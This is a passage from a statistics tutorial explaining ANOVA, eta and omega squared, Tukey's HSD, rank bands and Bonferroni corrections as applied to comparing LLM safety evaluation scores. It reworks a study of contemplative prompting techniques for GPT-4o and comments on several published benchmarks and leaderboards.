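| Empathetic tone | 15% |
| Constructive guidance | 10% |

The next table gives the published means and standard deviations for the 100 responses under each technique. The last column is the distance of each mean from the overall mean of 68.56.

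| Technique | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.42 | 17.04 | −9.14 |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | 14.46 | −3.91 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | 15.27 | +0.30 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | 14.83 | +0.82 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | 15.67 | +2.70 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | 14.64 | +3.07 |
| Contemplative alignment | 74.71 | 14.86 | +6.15 |

These figures are enough to rebuild the ANOVA without the individual scores. The squared distances in the last column sum to 154.1. Multiplying by the 100 responses per technique gives a between-technique sum of squares of about 15,413, and dividing by 6 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of about 2,569. The MSE is the average of the seven squared standard deviations, about 233.3, with 700 − 7 = 693 degrees of freedom. F is 2,569/233.3, or 11.01, which matches the published value of 11.0120. The 5% cutoff for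 these degrees of freedom is about 2.11, so the result is highly significant.

Comparing the means alone gives the same result. If the seven techniques were equally good, their means should have a variance of about 233.3/100, or 2.3. The actual variance is 25.7, eleven times as large.

It is less clear what the techniques differ in, because 40% of the composite's weight goes to wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, which the added instructions encouraged. Boundless care, for example, included an instruction to show compassionate concern for everyone GPT-4o's answer might affect. Two of the techniques also included instructions to acknowledge uncertainty where appropriate, and contemplative alignment included one to be honest about uncertainty, which is worth another 10% of the composite. The judge's instructions called for "depth, empathy, and constructive guidance rather than just simple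 refusals".

A plain refusal can therefore be entirely safe and still get a mediocre score. When one user in the study asked for help cheating on a test, GPT-4o under the standard technique declined in one sentence. If a response like this got 100 on the first four criteria and 0 on the last three, its weighted score would be 60, close to the standard technique's mean. Contemplative alignment's lead of 15.29 points over the standard technique could come entirely from a rise of about 38 points on the last three criteria, with no change in harmfulness.

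Some of that lead probably reflects safer answers. When a user asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's moral character, the standard technique produced advice on doing so, while contemplative alignment steered the user toward dialogue. But the published means combine all seven criteria, so they can't show how much of the gain was in safety. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by computing two scores for each response. Its safety index includes recognizing risk and referring users to help, and its care index covers empathy and constructive support. An evaluator can then see whether an instruction that makes a system warmer also makes it less safe.

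Another flaw in the contemplative study is that the judge's instructions define harmfulness as the extent to which a response could cause harm, and a rating of 100 as fully meeting the criterion. Taken literally, this would give the most harmful responses the highest rating on the most heavily weighted criterion. GPT-4o may well have scored in the intended direction anyway, but an ANOVA on the composite can't detect whether it did.

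### Eta squared

F depends on the number of prompts as well as on the size of the differences. Eta squared (η²) measures size more directly, as the share of the total variation that lies between systems:

η² = between-system sum of squares / total sum of squares

In the contemplative study, the choice of technique accounts for 15,413/177,105, or about 9%, of the variation in scores. The other 91% is variation among responses produced with the same technique. Much of this may come from differences between prompts, since some harmful requests are harder to handle well than others.

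Papers that report F without eta squared usually give enough information to calculate it. With the degrees of freedom for F written as df₁ (between) and df₂ (within):

η² = df₁ × F / (df₁ × F + df₂)

Partial eta squared, which statistical software often reports, equals eta squared in a one-way design (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*).

Eta squared tends to overstate differences, especially in small evaluations. Even when all the systems are equally safe, sampling error separates their means a little, and with normally distributed scores the expected value of eta squared is (k − 1)/(N − 1). For systems A to D that is 3/31, or about 0.10, so their eta squared of 0.12 is hardly more than chance would produce. For the contemplative study the expected value is only 0.009. Omega squared (ω²) corrects for most of this bias:

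ω² = (between-system sum of squares − (k − 1) × MSE) / (total sum of squares + MSE)

Omega squared is 0.03 for the invented scores and 0.08 for the study. The correction reverses their order, and omega squared is the better figure to report when an evaluation has few prompts.

By convention, researchers call an eta squared of 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large, so the contemplative result would count as medium. These labels mean little for safety. Lakens describes the similar labels for standardized differences between two means as arbitrary, and notes that even a very small effect matters if it reliably reduces suicides. A small drop in how often a chatbot encourages self-harm could matter more than a large improvement in its tone.

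### How safety scores strain the assumptions

The p-value from an F test is exact only if the errors are independent, have the same variance for every system and follow a normal distribution. Safety scores rarely meet all three conditions, but some violations matter much more than others.

**Independent observations.** The error in one score should not help predict the error in another. Safety evaluations usually break this condition by giving every system the same prompts, as the contemplative study did. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* also reused its prompts but accounted for this with a repeated-measures ANOVA or, when the scores weren't normally distributed, its rank-based equivalent, the Friedman test.

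Repeated runs create a different problem, and pass/fail scores near the ceiling make it worse. If a system refuses a certain harmful request every time, ten runs produce ten passes but little more information than one run, yet one-way ANOVA treats them as ten independent observations. In the extreme case, copying every score in the invented table ten times would raise F from 1.3 to 14.8, which is highly significant, without adding any information.

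ANOVA pools the systems' variances into one MSE, so the variances should be about equal. A Macmillan textbook accepts a ratio of up to two between the largest and smallest standard deviations. In the contemplative study, the ratio is 17.04/14.46, or about 1.2, well below that limit.

Pass/fail scores often break the equal-variance rule, because the pass rate p fixes the variance at p(1 − p). The standard deviation is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%, so even systems with pass rates of 95% and 99% break the rule. A bounded composite behaves similarly, since scores near 100 have little room to vary.

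Unequal variances have a limited effect on the overall F test for pass/fail scores. Systems with the same pass rate also have the same variance, so the equal-variance assumption holds whenever the null hypothesis is true. Unequal variances matter more when an evaluator uses the pooled MSE to compare particular systems. Suppose three systems answer 1,000 prompts each and pass 99%, 97% and 60% of them. The best system fails a third as often as the second-best, and their two-point gap is 3.2 standard errors when calculated from their own variances. The weakest system raises the pooled MSE so much that the same gap falls to 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant.

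For scores that aren't pass/fail, unequal sample sizes make unequal variances more harmful. In the simulations in *Analyzing lognormal data*, the false-positive rate of the t test, the two-group equivalent of ANOVA, stayed reasonably close to the intended level when the groups were the same size, but could rise when both sizes and variances differed. Evaluators usually give every system the same number of prompts, which offers some protection, but the sample sizes become unequal if they drop more failed or unreadable responses from some systems than from others.

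An evaluator can also formally test whether the systems' scores have equal variances. NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons* recommends Levene's test over Bartlett's when the scores may not be normally distributed, because non-normal scores can make Bartlett's test reject equal variances even when the variances are equal.

ANOVA assumes **roughly normal errors**, but bounded scores can't be exactly normal. A normal distribution with contemplative alignment's mean and standard deviation would put about 4% of responses above 100, the highest possible score. This has little effect on the F test, which depends mainly on the means, because the mean of 100 moderately skewed scores is close to normally distributed.

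Averaging over prompts does much less to make a system's mean score approximately normal when scores are near the ceiling. If a system fails 1% of the time, an evaluation with 100 prompts will record no failures about 37% of the time, one failure 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The mean therefore usually takes one of a few values, and its distribution is skewed toward more failures. When each system has only a handful of failures, the p-value from an F test is unreliable even if the evaluation has many prompts.

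### Alternatives to the standard F test

Three other tests relax the conditions on variance or shape, but their null hypotheses differ, so they aren't interchangeable.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's ANOVA | All the means are equal, whatever the variances | Composite scores with unequal variances |
| Kruskal-Wallis | All the systems' scores have the same distribution | Skewed or ordinal scores where rank matters more than size |
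| Logistic regression | All the systems have the same odds of passing | Pass/fail scores |

**Welch's ANOVA** weights each system by its number of scores divided by their variance, so noisy means count for less. It also reduces the within-system degrees of freedom to account for uncertainty in those variances. Delacre (2020) argued from simulations that psychologists should prefer it to the classical F test because equal variances are often unrealistic. The same argument applies to most composite safety scores. The choice makes little difference in the contemplative study, where the published table gives a Welch F of about 10.0 with 6 and 308 degrees of freedom, still far beyond the 5% cutoff. Welch's method fails when a system passes every prompt, because its variance is then zero and its weight infinite.

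**The Kruskal-Wallis test** replaces all the scores with their ranks in one combined list and tests whether some systems' ranks are higher than others'. NIST describes it as a comparison of medians, which is accurate only if the systems' scores have similarly shaped distributions. The test also discards the size of each failure, a serious loss in safety work. Suppose one system scores close to 80 on every prompt, while another scores 85 on nine prompts out of ten and 35 on the tenth, so both have a mean of about 80. With enough prompts, the second system would rank significantly higher despite its bad failures, because its responses score higher nine times in ten. For pass/fail scores, the test with the usual correction for ties is nearly identical to a chi-squared test on the pass rates, so it adds almost nothing.

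**Logistic regression** models the odds of passing, p/(1 − p). To test whether the systems differ, an evaluator fits the model with and without separate terms for the systems and compares the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. The regression also gives an odds ratio for each system against a reference. Pass rates of 99% and 97% are only two percentage points apart, but their odds are 99 to 1 and about 32 to 1, a ratio of about 3.1. If a system never fails, its estimated odds are infinite, but the likelihood-ratio test still works.

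An ordinal version handles graded scores such as unsafe, borderline and safe. The documentation for vitals, a tidyverse evaluation package for R, applies it to three models that answered 25 questions about R. A judge graded each answer as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.86 on one run per question, and 0.27 on all three runs with a term added for question difficulty. Neither analysis found a significant difference between the models.

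That added term was necessary because ordinary logistic regression, like Welch's ANOVA and Kruskal-Wallis, also assumes independent observations. An evaluator who switches to one of these methods because the scores look skewed still has to account for shared prompts or repeated runs, which are probably the bigger problem.

### What a significant F leaves open

A significant F doesn't identify which systems differ, and guessing from the means can miss some of the differences. In the contemplative study, the standard technique accounts for 54% of the between-technique sum of squares, but an ANOVA on the other six techniques also gives a significant F of 5.1, so at least two of the contemplative techniques differ from each other.

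F also does not measure how large the differences are. If the study had produced the same means and standard deviations with 1,000 prompts instead of 100, F would have been about 110, while eta squared would still have been about 0.09. With ten prompts, F would have been 1.1 and not significant.

F doesn't show the direction of the differences either, because squaring removes their signs. If the standard technique had scored 74.71 and contemplative alignment 59.42, F would still be 11.01, but the study would have been evidence that the combined instructions made GPT-4o's scores worse. In the actual study, every technique except emptiness scored significantly higher than the standard one by Tukey's test.

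## Tukey's test for which pairs of systems differ

Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test, which the American statistician John Tukey developed around 1950, identifies which pairs of systems differ after an ANOVA gives a significant F. It compares the difference between each pair's mean scores with a single threshold, set so that equally safe systems would rarely produce any difference above it.

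Tukey's test bases its threshold on how far apart the highest and lowest of k sample means tend to fall when the true means are all equal. If this widest gap is below the threshold, every other gap is too, so the test can limit false positives across all k(k − 1)/2 comparisons at once. Montana State University's *Multiple (pair-wise) comparisons using Tukey's HSD and the compact letter display* explains that the test sets the threshold so that the widest gap stays below it in 95% of datasets where the true means are equal.

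### The studentized range

The widest gap, measured in standard errors of a single mean, is the studentized range:

q = (highest mean − lowest mean) / √(MSE/n)

MSE is the mean square error from the ANOVA, and n is the number of scores per system. "Studentized" means that the standard error is estimated from the data. When all the true means are equal, the distribution of q depends only on the number of systems and the degrees of freedom of the MSE. For a large evaluation, the table gives the value that q then exceeds 5% of the time.

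| Systems | Critical q | Equivalent gap, in standard errors of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 4.17 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 5.01 | 3.54 |

The last column is q divided by √2, because the difference between two means has a standard error √2 times that of one mean. With two systems, the threshold is 1.96. *Logical contradictions in the One-way ANOVA and Tukey-Kramer multiple comparisons tests* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) proves that Tukey's test and ANOVA always agree in that case. With 20 systems, a gap has to be about 1.8 times as wide as with two to be significant.

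Multiplying the critical q by the standard error of a mean gives the threshold in points:

HSD = q × √(MSE/n)

For the invented systems A to D, the MSE is 126.8 with 28 degrees of freedom. The critical q for an evaluation this small is about 3.86, so the HSD is 3.86 × √(126.8/8), or 15.4 points. A's ten-point lead over D is well below this threshold. If all four systems were equally safe, the best and worst would still differ by ten points or more about 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% for A and D alone.

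The HSD also gives a simultaneous confidence interval for each difference between two systems' true means. The interval is the observed difference plus or minus the HSD, and in 95% of evaluations all the intervals contain the true differences. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) notes that the 95% is exact when every mean is equally precise. In that case, no other method that gives every pair an interval of the same width can make the intervals shorter while keeping the 95%.

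If the systems have different numbers of scores, the Tukey-Kramer version calculates a separate threshold for each pair:

threshold = q × √((MSE/2) × (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ))

This version is slightly conservative, with a family-wise error rate below 5%. Montana State University warns that unequal variances or non-normal scores can raise this rate. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* describes the test as quite robust to non-normal scores but says that evaluators should not violate the assumption of independent observations. Testing systems on the same prompts violates this assumption. Mixed models can account for the shared prompts, but Mandujano Reyes points out that Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate only approximately in these models.

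### The seven prompting techniques

The contemplative prompting study treated the seven techniques' scores as independent. Its q is about 4.17 and its MSE is 233.3, so the HSD is 4.17 × √(233.3/100), or about 6.4 points. The table shows the gap in mean score for all 21 pairs. Gaps larger than the HSD are in bold.

| | Standard | Emptiness | Prior relaxation | Mindfulness | Non-duality | Boundless care |
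|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emptiness** | 5.23 | | | | | |
| **Prior relaxation** | **9.44** | 4.21 | | | | |
| **Mindfulness** | **9.96** | 4.73 | 0.52 | | | |
| **Non-duality** | **11.84** | **6.61** | 2.40 | 1.88 | | |
| **Boundless care** | **12.21** | **6.98** | 2.77 | 2.25 | 0.37 | |
| **Contemplative alignment** | **15.29** | **10.06** | 5.85 | 5.33 | 3.45 | 3.08 |

Eight of the 21 pairs differ significantly. Five involve the standard technique, and the other three involve emptiness. Without correction, the threshold would be about 4.2 points, and 12 pairs would exceed it.

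Emptiness, one of the techniques affected by the correction, scored 5.2 points above the standard technique. Testing only that pair would give a p-value of about 0.016, but Laukkonen and colleagues report 0.19, which matches Tukey's test for seven groups. The simultaneous interval runs from −1.1 to 11.6 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large benefit from the emptiness instructions.

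The published table covers only the six comparisons with the standard technique. It omits the comparisons needed to judge whether combining the principles helps, although the abstract says that the prompts improve performance "particularly when combined". Contemplative alignment, the combined prompt, had the highest mean, but it scored only 3.1 points above boundless care, the best single-principle prompt. That difference is not significant, since its interval runs from −3.3 to 9.5 points. The combined prompt also does not differ significantly from non-duality, mindfulness or prior relaxation.

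There would be no clear winner even without the correction, because a gap of 3.1 points is only 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant in an uncorrected test. If the true gap were 3.1 points, an evaluator using Tukey's threshold and independent responses would need about 700 prompts per technique to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### When F and Tukey's test disagree

ANOVA and Tukey's test can give different results because F depends on how far all the means lie from the overall mean, while Tukey's test finds a significant pair only if the highest and lowest means are far enough apart. Suppose four systems have the same scatter and number of prompts as A to D, so the cutoff for F is 2.95 and the HSD is 15.4 points. Two sets of means show how each test can be significant without the other.

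| Means | Widest gap | F | F significant? | Any pair significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 83, 83 | 13 | 3.55 | Yes | No |
| 68, 76, 76, 84 | 16 | 2.69 | No | Yes |

In the top row, all four means are far from the overall mean of 76.5. They give good evidence that the upper two systems score higher as a group than the lower two, but no single pair is far enough apart to be significant in Tukey's test. At least one published safety study had this result. In the bottom row, the means of the two middle systems equal the overall mean. These systems add nothing to the between-system sum of squares but still add to its degrees of freedom, which lowers F.

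Gurvich and Naumova used simulated data to produce both kinds of disagreement between ANOVA and Tukey's test. They drew samples of three groups, each with ten observations, from normal distributions with true means of 10, 25 and 40. In one sample, ANOVA gave a p-value of 0.048, while the smallest p-value from Tukey's test was 0.060. In another, ANOVA gave 0.056, but Tukey's test gave 0.0496 for the difference between the lowest and highest groups.

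A nonsignificant F is not evidence that all three means are equal. They therefore go too far in calling the second result a logical contradiction on the grounds that three means can't all be equal if two of them differ. All three true means differed in these simulations, so every nonsignificant result was a false negative, and the two tests disagreed because they had different false negatives.

### Whether Tukey's test needs a significant F first

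Textbooks and guides disagree about whether to run Tukey's test after a nonsignificant F. Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* teaches it as a follow-up to a significant ANOVA, and *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, says the same of all such tests. For language models, Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall test before any pairwise claim, reasoning that F controls the family-wise error rate with a single test.

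OnlineStatBook says there is no logical or statistical reason to require an ANOVA first. Gurvich and Naumova quote the statistician Jason Hsu, who called it "an unfortunate common practice" to compare pairs only after a significant overall test. *Comparing multiple comparisons* (Midway, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) cites similar advice that evaluators should run a multiple comparison procedure whatever the ANOVA shows, unless the procedure is Scheffé's test, which always agrees with the ANOVA's F test.

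The requirement makes more sense for an older procedure, Fisher's least significant difference, which runs ordinary uncorrected t tests after a significant F. The F test is that procedure's only protection against false positives, and it is enough for three systems but not for more. Documentation for the statistics package SAS, hosted by Simon Fraser University, gives an example with ten means, nine of them equal and one far from the rest. F is then almost certain to be significant, so the procedure runs 36 uncorrected tests among the nine equal means. The chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 84%.

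Tukey's test holds the family-wise error rate at 5% by itself. Also requiring a significant F can only remove findings, including real ones like the 16-point gap in the example above. The case against the requirement is therefore stronger when an evaluator wants to know which systems differ. An evaluator who only wants to know whether any of the systems differ should use the F-test.

*To adjust or not to adjust?*, a paper on statistics in sports science, also bases the choice of test on the question. It further argues that comparisons after a significant overall test need no correction if they only describe an effect that the test has already established. The SAS example shows why this is risky for a leaderboard. One very unsafe model could make F significant, and readers would probably take any uncorrected differences among the other models as findings.

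The order made no difference in the contemplative study, because F was highly significant.

### Ties, letters and rank bands

"Not significantly different" is not transitive, so two systems can differ significantly even when neither differs significantly from a third. In the contemplative study, emptiness does not differ significantly from mindfulness or the standard technique, but mindfulness scores significantly higher than the standard technique. The gap between those two is 10 points, which exceeds the HSD, while emptiness falls between them and is within the HSD of both.

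This is not a contradiction, because two systems can tie without being equal. OnlineStatBook gives the example of an experiment on how leniently people treat someone who smiles. A false smile led to significantly more leniency than a neutral expression, but a miserable smile did not differ significantly from either. The miserable smile's true effect may equal one of the other two or lie between them.

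A compact letter display summarizes such results by giving two systems a shared letter if they do not differ significantly. The next table also lists each technique's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one more than the number of techniques that significantly beat it, and the worst is seven minus the number it significantly beats.

| Technique | Mean | Letters | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
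| Contemplative alignment | 74.71 | a | 1–5 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | a | 1–5 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | a | 1–5 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | a b | 1–6 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | a b | 1–6 |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | b c | 4–7 |
| Standard | 59.42 | c | 6–7 |

Mindfulness and prior relaxation share one letter with the top three and another with emptiness, so the techniques don't divide into separate tiers. The letters also don't show how large each gap is. Emptiness and non-duality share no letter, but their gap of 6.6 points is barely above the threshold.

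Rank bands are easier to read, and Al Mohamad and colleagues proved that bands built from Tukey's test simultaneously contain all the true ranks at least 95% of the time. Any system whose band starts at 1 could be the best, as five of the seven techniques in this study could. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) places a model in the top k only if its worst possible rank is k or better. By that rule, three techniques are in the top five, but none is certain to be in the top four.

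*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by the performance of their code, reports the number of "leaders", or models that no other model significantly beats. On one of its two sets of problems, two models were leaders for speed, but all 13 were leaders for peak memory use because no pair differed significantly. Ranking the models by average score would still have put one first for memory.

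Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models across the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that three of them could each rank fourth. They corrected for the comparisons involving one model at a time, so the 95% confidence applies to each rank band separately, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence in all the bands at once. That is enough for a developer interested only in its own model, but a leaderboard that names whichever model ranks first needs the joint guarantee.

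Evaluators sometimes build rank bands by bootstrapping, which means resampling the scores many times and recording each system's rank each time. This fails when systems are equally good, because chance differences in the original scores carry over into the resamples. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap bands contained the true ranks about 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for bands from corrected pairwise tests.

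### Tests for other questions

Tukey's test suits an evaluator who cares equally about every pair of systems. Other tests cover a narrower or broader set of comparisons, so their thresholds differ. The last column of the table shows each test applied to the contemplative study.

| Question | Test | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Which of all the pairs differ? | Tukey | 6.4 |
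| Which systems differ from one baseline? | Dunnett | 5.6 |
| Which systems could be the best? | Hsu | 5.0 |
| Which pairs differ if the variances are unequal? | Games-Howell | 6.1 to 6.9 |
| Which differences exist among any combinations of means? | Scheffé | 7.7 for a pair |

**Dunnett's test** compares each system with a single control group. JMP's *Multiple Comparisons* notes that it needs a smaller adjustment than Tukey's because it makes fewer comparisons. All six rows of the published table in the contemplative study compare a technique with the standard one, so Laukkonen and colleagues corrected for 21 comparisons but reported six. Dunnett's test would have lowered the p-value for emptiness from 0.19 to about 0.07, which is still not significant, and would not have changed the conclusions for the other five techniques.

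**Hsu's comparison with the best** estimates how far each system's mean is from the best of the others. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for multiple comparisons in One-Way ANOVA* explains that the upper end of each interval is never below zero. An upper end of exactly zero rules a system out as the single best. In the contemplative study, this happens to any technique whose mean is more than about 5.0 points below the highest. This excludes mindfulness and prior relaxation, leaving three candidates instead of the five left by Tukey's test. A developer who wants to choose one safety prompt should probably use Hsu's test.

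**The Games-Howell test** uses the same studentized range distribution as Tukey's but calculates each pair's standard error and degrees of freedom from those two systems alone. In the contemplative study, the same eight pairs are significant under both tests because the techniques' variances are similar. The choice of test matters more when one system's scores vary widely and inflate the pooled MSE. Midway and colleagues list Games-Howell among nonparametric tests, which is misleading because it compares means.

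**Scheffé's test** covers every possible contrast, which is any weighted sum of the means whose weights sum to zero. An evaluator can use it to compare one group of systems with another, even after looking at the results. Its threshold is √((k − 1) × the cutoff for F) standard errors of the contrast, about 3.56 in the contemplative study. If F is significant, at least one contrast must be too, though it may not be a difference between two systems. Because the test covers every contrast, it is a poor choice for comparing pairs, and only six of the study's 21 pairs would pass.

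A weaker version of the claim about combining principles is that contemplative alignment scores higher than the average of the four single-principle prompts, which can be checked with Scheffé's test. That average is 69.2, so the gap is 5.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors, just short of Scheffé's threshold of 6.1 points. If the study had planned this as its only comparison, the gap would have been significant (p ≈ 0.001).

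## The Bonferroni correction and what it is applied to

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests in the family. An evaluator who compares four systems in six pairs calls a pair significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Unlike Tukey's test, which works only for differences between means, the correction works for any set of p-values, whether they come from t tests, F tests or tests on pass rates. The phrase "Bonferroni-corrected ANOVA" is therefore ambiguous about which p-values the evaluator corrected.

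### Why dividing by the number of tests works

The proof uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a family has m tests, each run at a threshold of α/m, and m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Only those m₀ tests can give a false positive, so:

P(at least one false positive) ≤ sum of the m₀ separate false-positive probabilities

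≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the family-wise error rate is at most 5%.

The proof does not require the tests to be independent. If two tests give false positives in the same evaluation, the sum counts that evaluation twice, so the bound is higher than the actual error rate. For six pairs of equally safe systems, the actual chance of at least one false positive would be 5% if false positives never coincided, 4.9% if the tests were independent and 0.8% if all six always gave the same result. The correction keeps this chance at or below 5% in every case, but it loses power when the tests tend to give false positives together.

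The Bonferroni correction can't fix dependence between the observations within a test, which is a separate problem from overlap between tests. *Mind the GAP* used a threshold of 0.0028 for its 18 planned comparisons, but each test pooled repeated runs and variants of the same scenarios as if they were independent, which the paper acknowledges underestimates the standard errors. In a reanalysis with one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 significant results remained significant.

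Multiplying each p-value by m, with a maximum of 1, and comparing the result with 0.05 gives the same decisions as dividing the threshold by m. Doing both applies the correction twice. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), which compared human and model responses on five dimensions, warns against doing both. With five tests, a result would then need an uncorrected p-value below 0.002 instead of 0.01.

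The thresholds can differ across tests, as long as they add up to 0.05 and the evaluator fixes them before seeing the data. For five domains, an evaluator most concerned about self-harm could test that domain at 0.03 and the other four at 0.005 each.

### Three meanings of "Bonferroni-corrected ANOVA"

An evaluator may have corrected **several F tests**. With a separate ANOVA on each of five sub-scores, each F test has a threshold of 0.01. One ANOVA with several factors also produces several F tests. If it tests the model, the system prompt and their interaction, there are three, each with a threshold of 0.0167. *Human and LLM Facilitation* corrected its Friedman tests for the effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, in this way across five dimensions.

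*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* compared three system prompts on two indices, both overall and within four domains. That makes ten tests at the 5% threshold, not counting the separate analyses for each model. If the system prompts made no difference, these ten tests would produce 0.5 false positives on average.

The phrase can also mean **pairwise t tests after one ANOVA**, used in place of Tukey's test. The F test's threshold stays at 0.05, and the correction applies only to the pairwise p-values. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff* did this for the three pairs of system prompts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) used the rank-based equivalents to compare three OpenAI models on several dimensions of psychological safety, with a threshold of 0.0167 for each pair. That threshold covers only the three pairs on one dimension, so each additional dimension adds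 its own 5% risk of a false positive.

Finally, an evaluator may have applied the correction on top of Tukey's test. Within one family this is a mistake, because Tukey-adjusted p-values already account for all the pairs. In the contemplative prompting study, also dividing the threshold by 21 would raise the smallest significant gap from 6.4 points to about 8.4. Two of the eight significant pairs would no longer be significant, and the family-wise error rate would fall to about 0.24%, far below the intended 5%.

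Combining the Bonferroni correction with Tukey's test is legitimate when each corrects for a different set of comparisons. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) compared three versions of a dialogue model on four measures and ran Tukey's test separately on each measure. Nine of the 12 adjusted p-values are below 0.05. Tukey's test corrects for the three pairs within a measure but not for the four measures, so an evaluator who wants one error rate for all 12 comparisons should use a threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which six of the p-values meet.

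### How the family moves the threshold

Suppose an evaluator has scored 20 systems on five sub-scores and combined the sub-scores into a composite. The table shows the Bonferroni threshold for six possible families of tests, and the gap between two systems needed to meet each threshold in a large evaluation.

| Family of comparisons | Tests | Threshold for p | Smallest significant gap, in standard errors |
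|---|---|---|---|
| One planned pair, composite only | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| One planned pair, each sub-score | 5 | 0.01 | 2.58 |
| 19 systems against a baseline, composite only | 19 | 0.0026 | 3.01 |
| 19 systems against a baseline, each sub-score | 95 | 0.00053 | 3.47 |
| All pairs, composite only | 190 | 0.00026 | 3.65 |
| All pairs, each sub-score | 950 | 0.000053 | 4.04 |

An uncorrected p-value of 0.001 is significant in the first three families but not in the others, so the evaluator has to state the family along with the result.

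A large family of tests needs fewer extra prompts than its threshold suggests. Between the top and bottom rows, the threshold for p falls by a factor of 950, but the gap needed for significance only about doubles, because large gaps so rarely arise by chance. To detect a given gap with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 2.6 times as many prompts for 190 tests as for one, and 3.0 times as many for 950. Testing every pair on all five sub-scores therefore takes only about 18% more prompts than testing every pair on the composite, assuming the gaps are equally large relative to the noise. The extra prompts are probably worthwhile for an evaluator who wants to say on which sub-scores the systems differ.

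Published evaluations differ in which comparisons they correct together. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models and treated each benchmark as its own family. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.00042. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the Italian model EngGPT2 averaged 42.5% over eight attempts and GPT-5 nano averaged 75.0%. The gap is 3.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.001), which would be significant in a single test but not after correction for 120 pairs. Sassella and colleagues suggest that the small number of problems explains why EngGPT2 did not differ significantly from the best models.

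*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, reported corrections over two families, 13 contrasts and all 40 results. It added both corrections after the results were known and labeled them post hoc. Reporting a narrow and a broad family is sensible when nobody fixed the family in advance, because readers can see which findings depend on the choice of family.

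Interactive leaderboards make the family of tests hard to define. The *Alignment Leaderboard* from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, scores models on 37 behaviors such as sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks. It applies a Bonferroni correction to its pairwise tests and gives the example of 12 models, which require 66 tests. The significance threshold is then 0.00076, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. But visitors can also filter the rankings by behavior, and comparing all 12 models on every behavior would take 2,442 tests. A correction for 66 tests doesn't account for a visitor searching through all of them for the most striking gap.

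The leaderboard's target of 32 scenarios per behavior also looks too low for such comparisons. The target is meant to give 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and it does so for a single paired test at the 5% threshold. At the corrected threshold for 66 pairs, power would fall below 30%, and 80% power would require more than 70 scenarios.

### Bonferroni or Tukey

When an evaluator compares all pairs, Tukey's test has a slightly lower cutoff than Bonferroni's. The table gives both cutoffs for large evaluations, in standard errors of a difference. The last column shows how many planned pairs an evaluator can test before Bonferroni's cutoff exceeds Tukey's.

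| Systems | All pairs | Tukey | Bonferroni, all pairs | Bonferroni is lower for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.57 | 2.64 | up to 4 pairs |
| 7 | 21 | 2.95 | 3.04 | up to 15 pairs |
| 20 | 190 | 3.54 | 3.65 | up to about 125 pairs |

When all pairs are compared, Tukey's cutoff is lower than Bonferroni's because it uses the exact distribution of the largest difference between group means, while the union bound behind Bonferroni does not account for the overlap between pairs. In the contemplative study, Bonferroni's threshold would be 6.6 points instead of Tukey's 6.4. The same eight pairs would be significant, although emptiness and non-duality would exceed the threshold by only about 0.02 points.

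Bonferroni is better when the evaluator plans only some of the comparisons, because Tukey's cutoff covers every pair, even those not tested. Penn State's *Other Pairwise Mean Comparison Methods* recommends Tukey for pairwise comparisons but considers Bonferroni better when there are about as many contrasts as groups. The table suggests that this rule is cautious, since with seven systems Bonferroni has the lower cutoff for as many as 15 planned pairs. For the six comparisons with the standard technique in the contemplative study, Bonferroni's threshold is 5.7 points, almost as low as the 5.6 of Dunnett's test.

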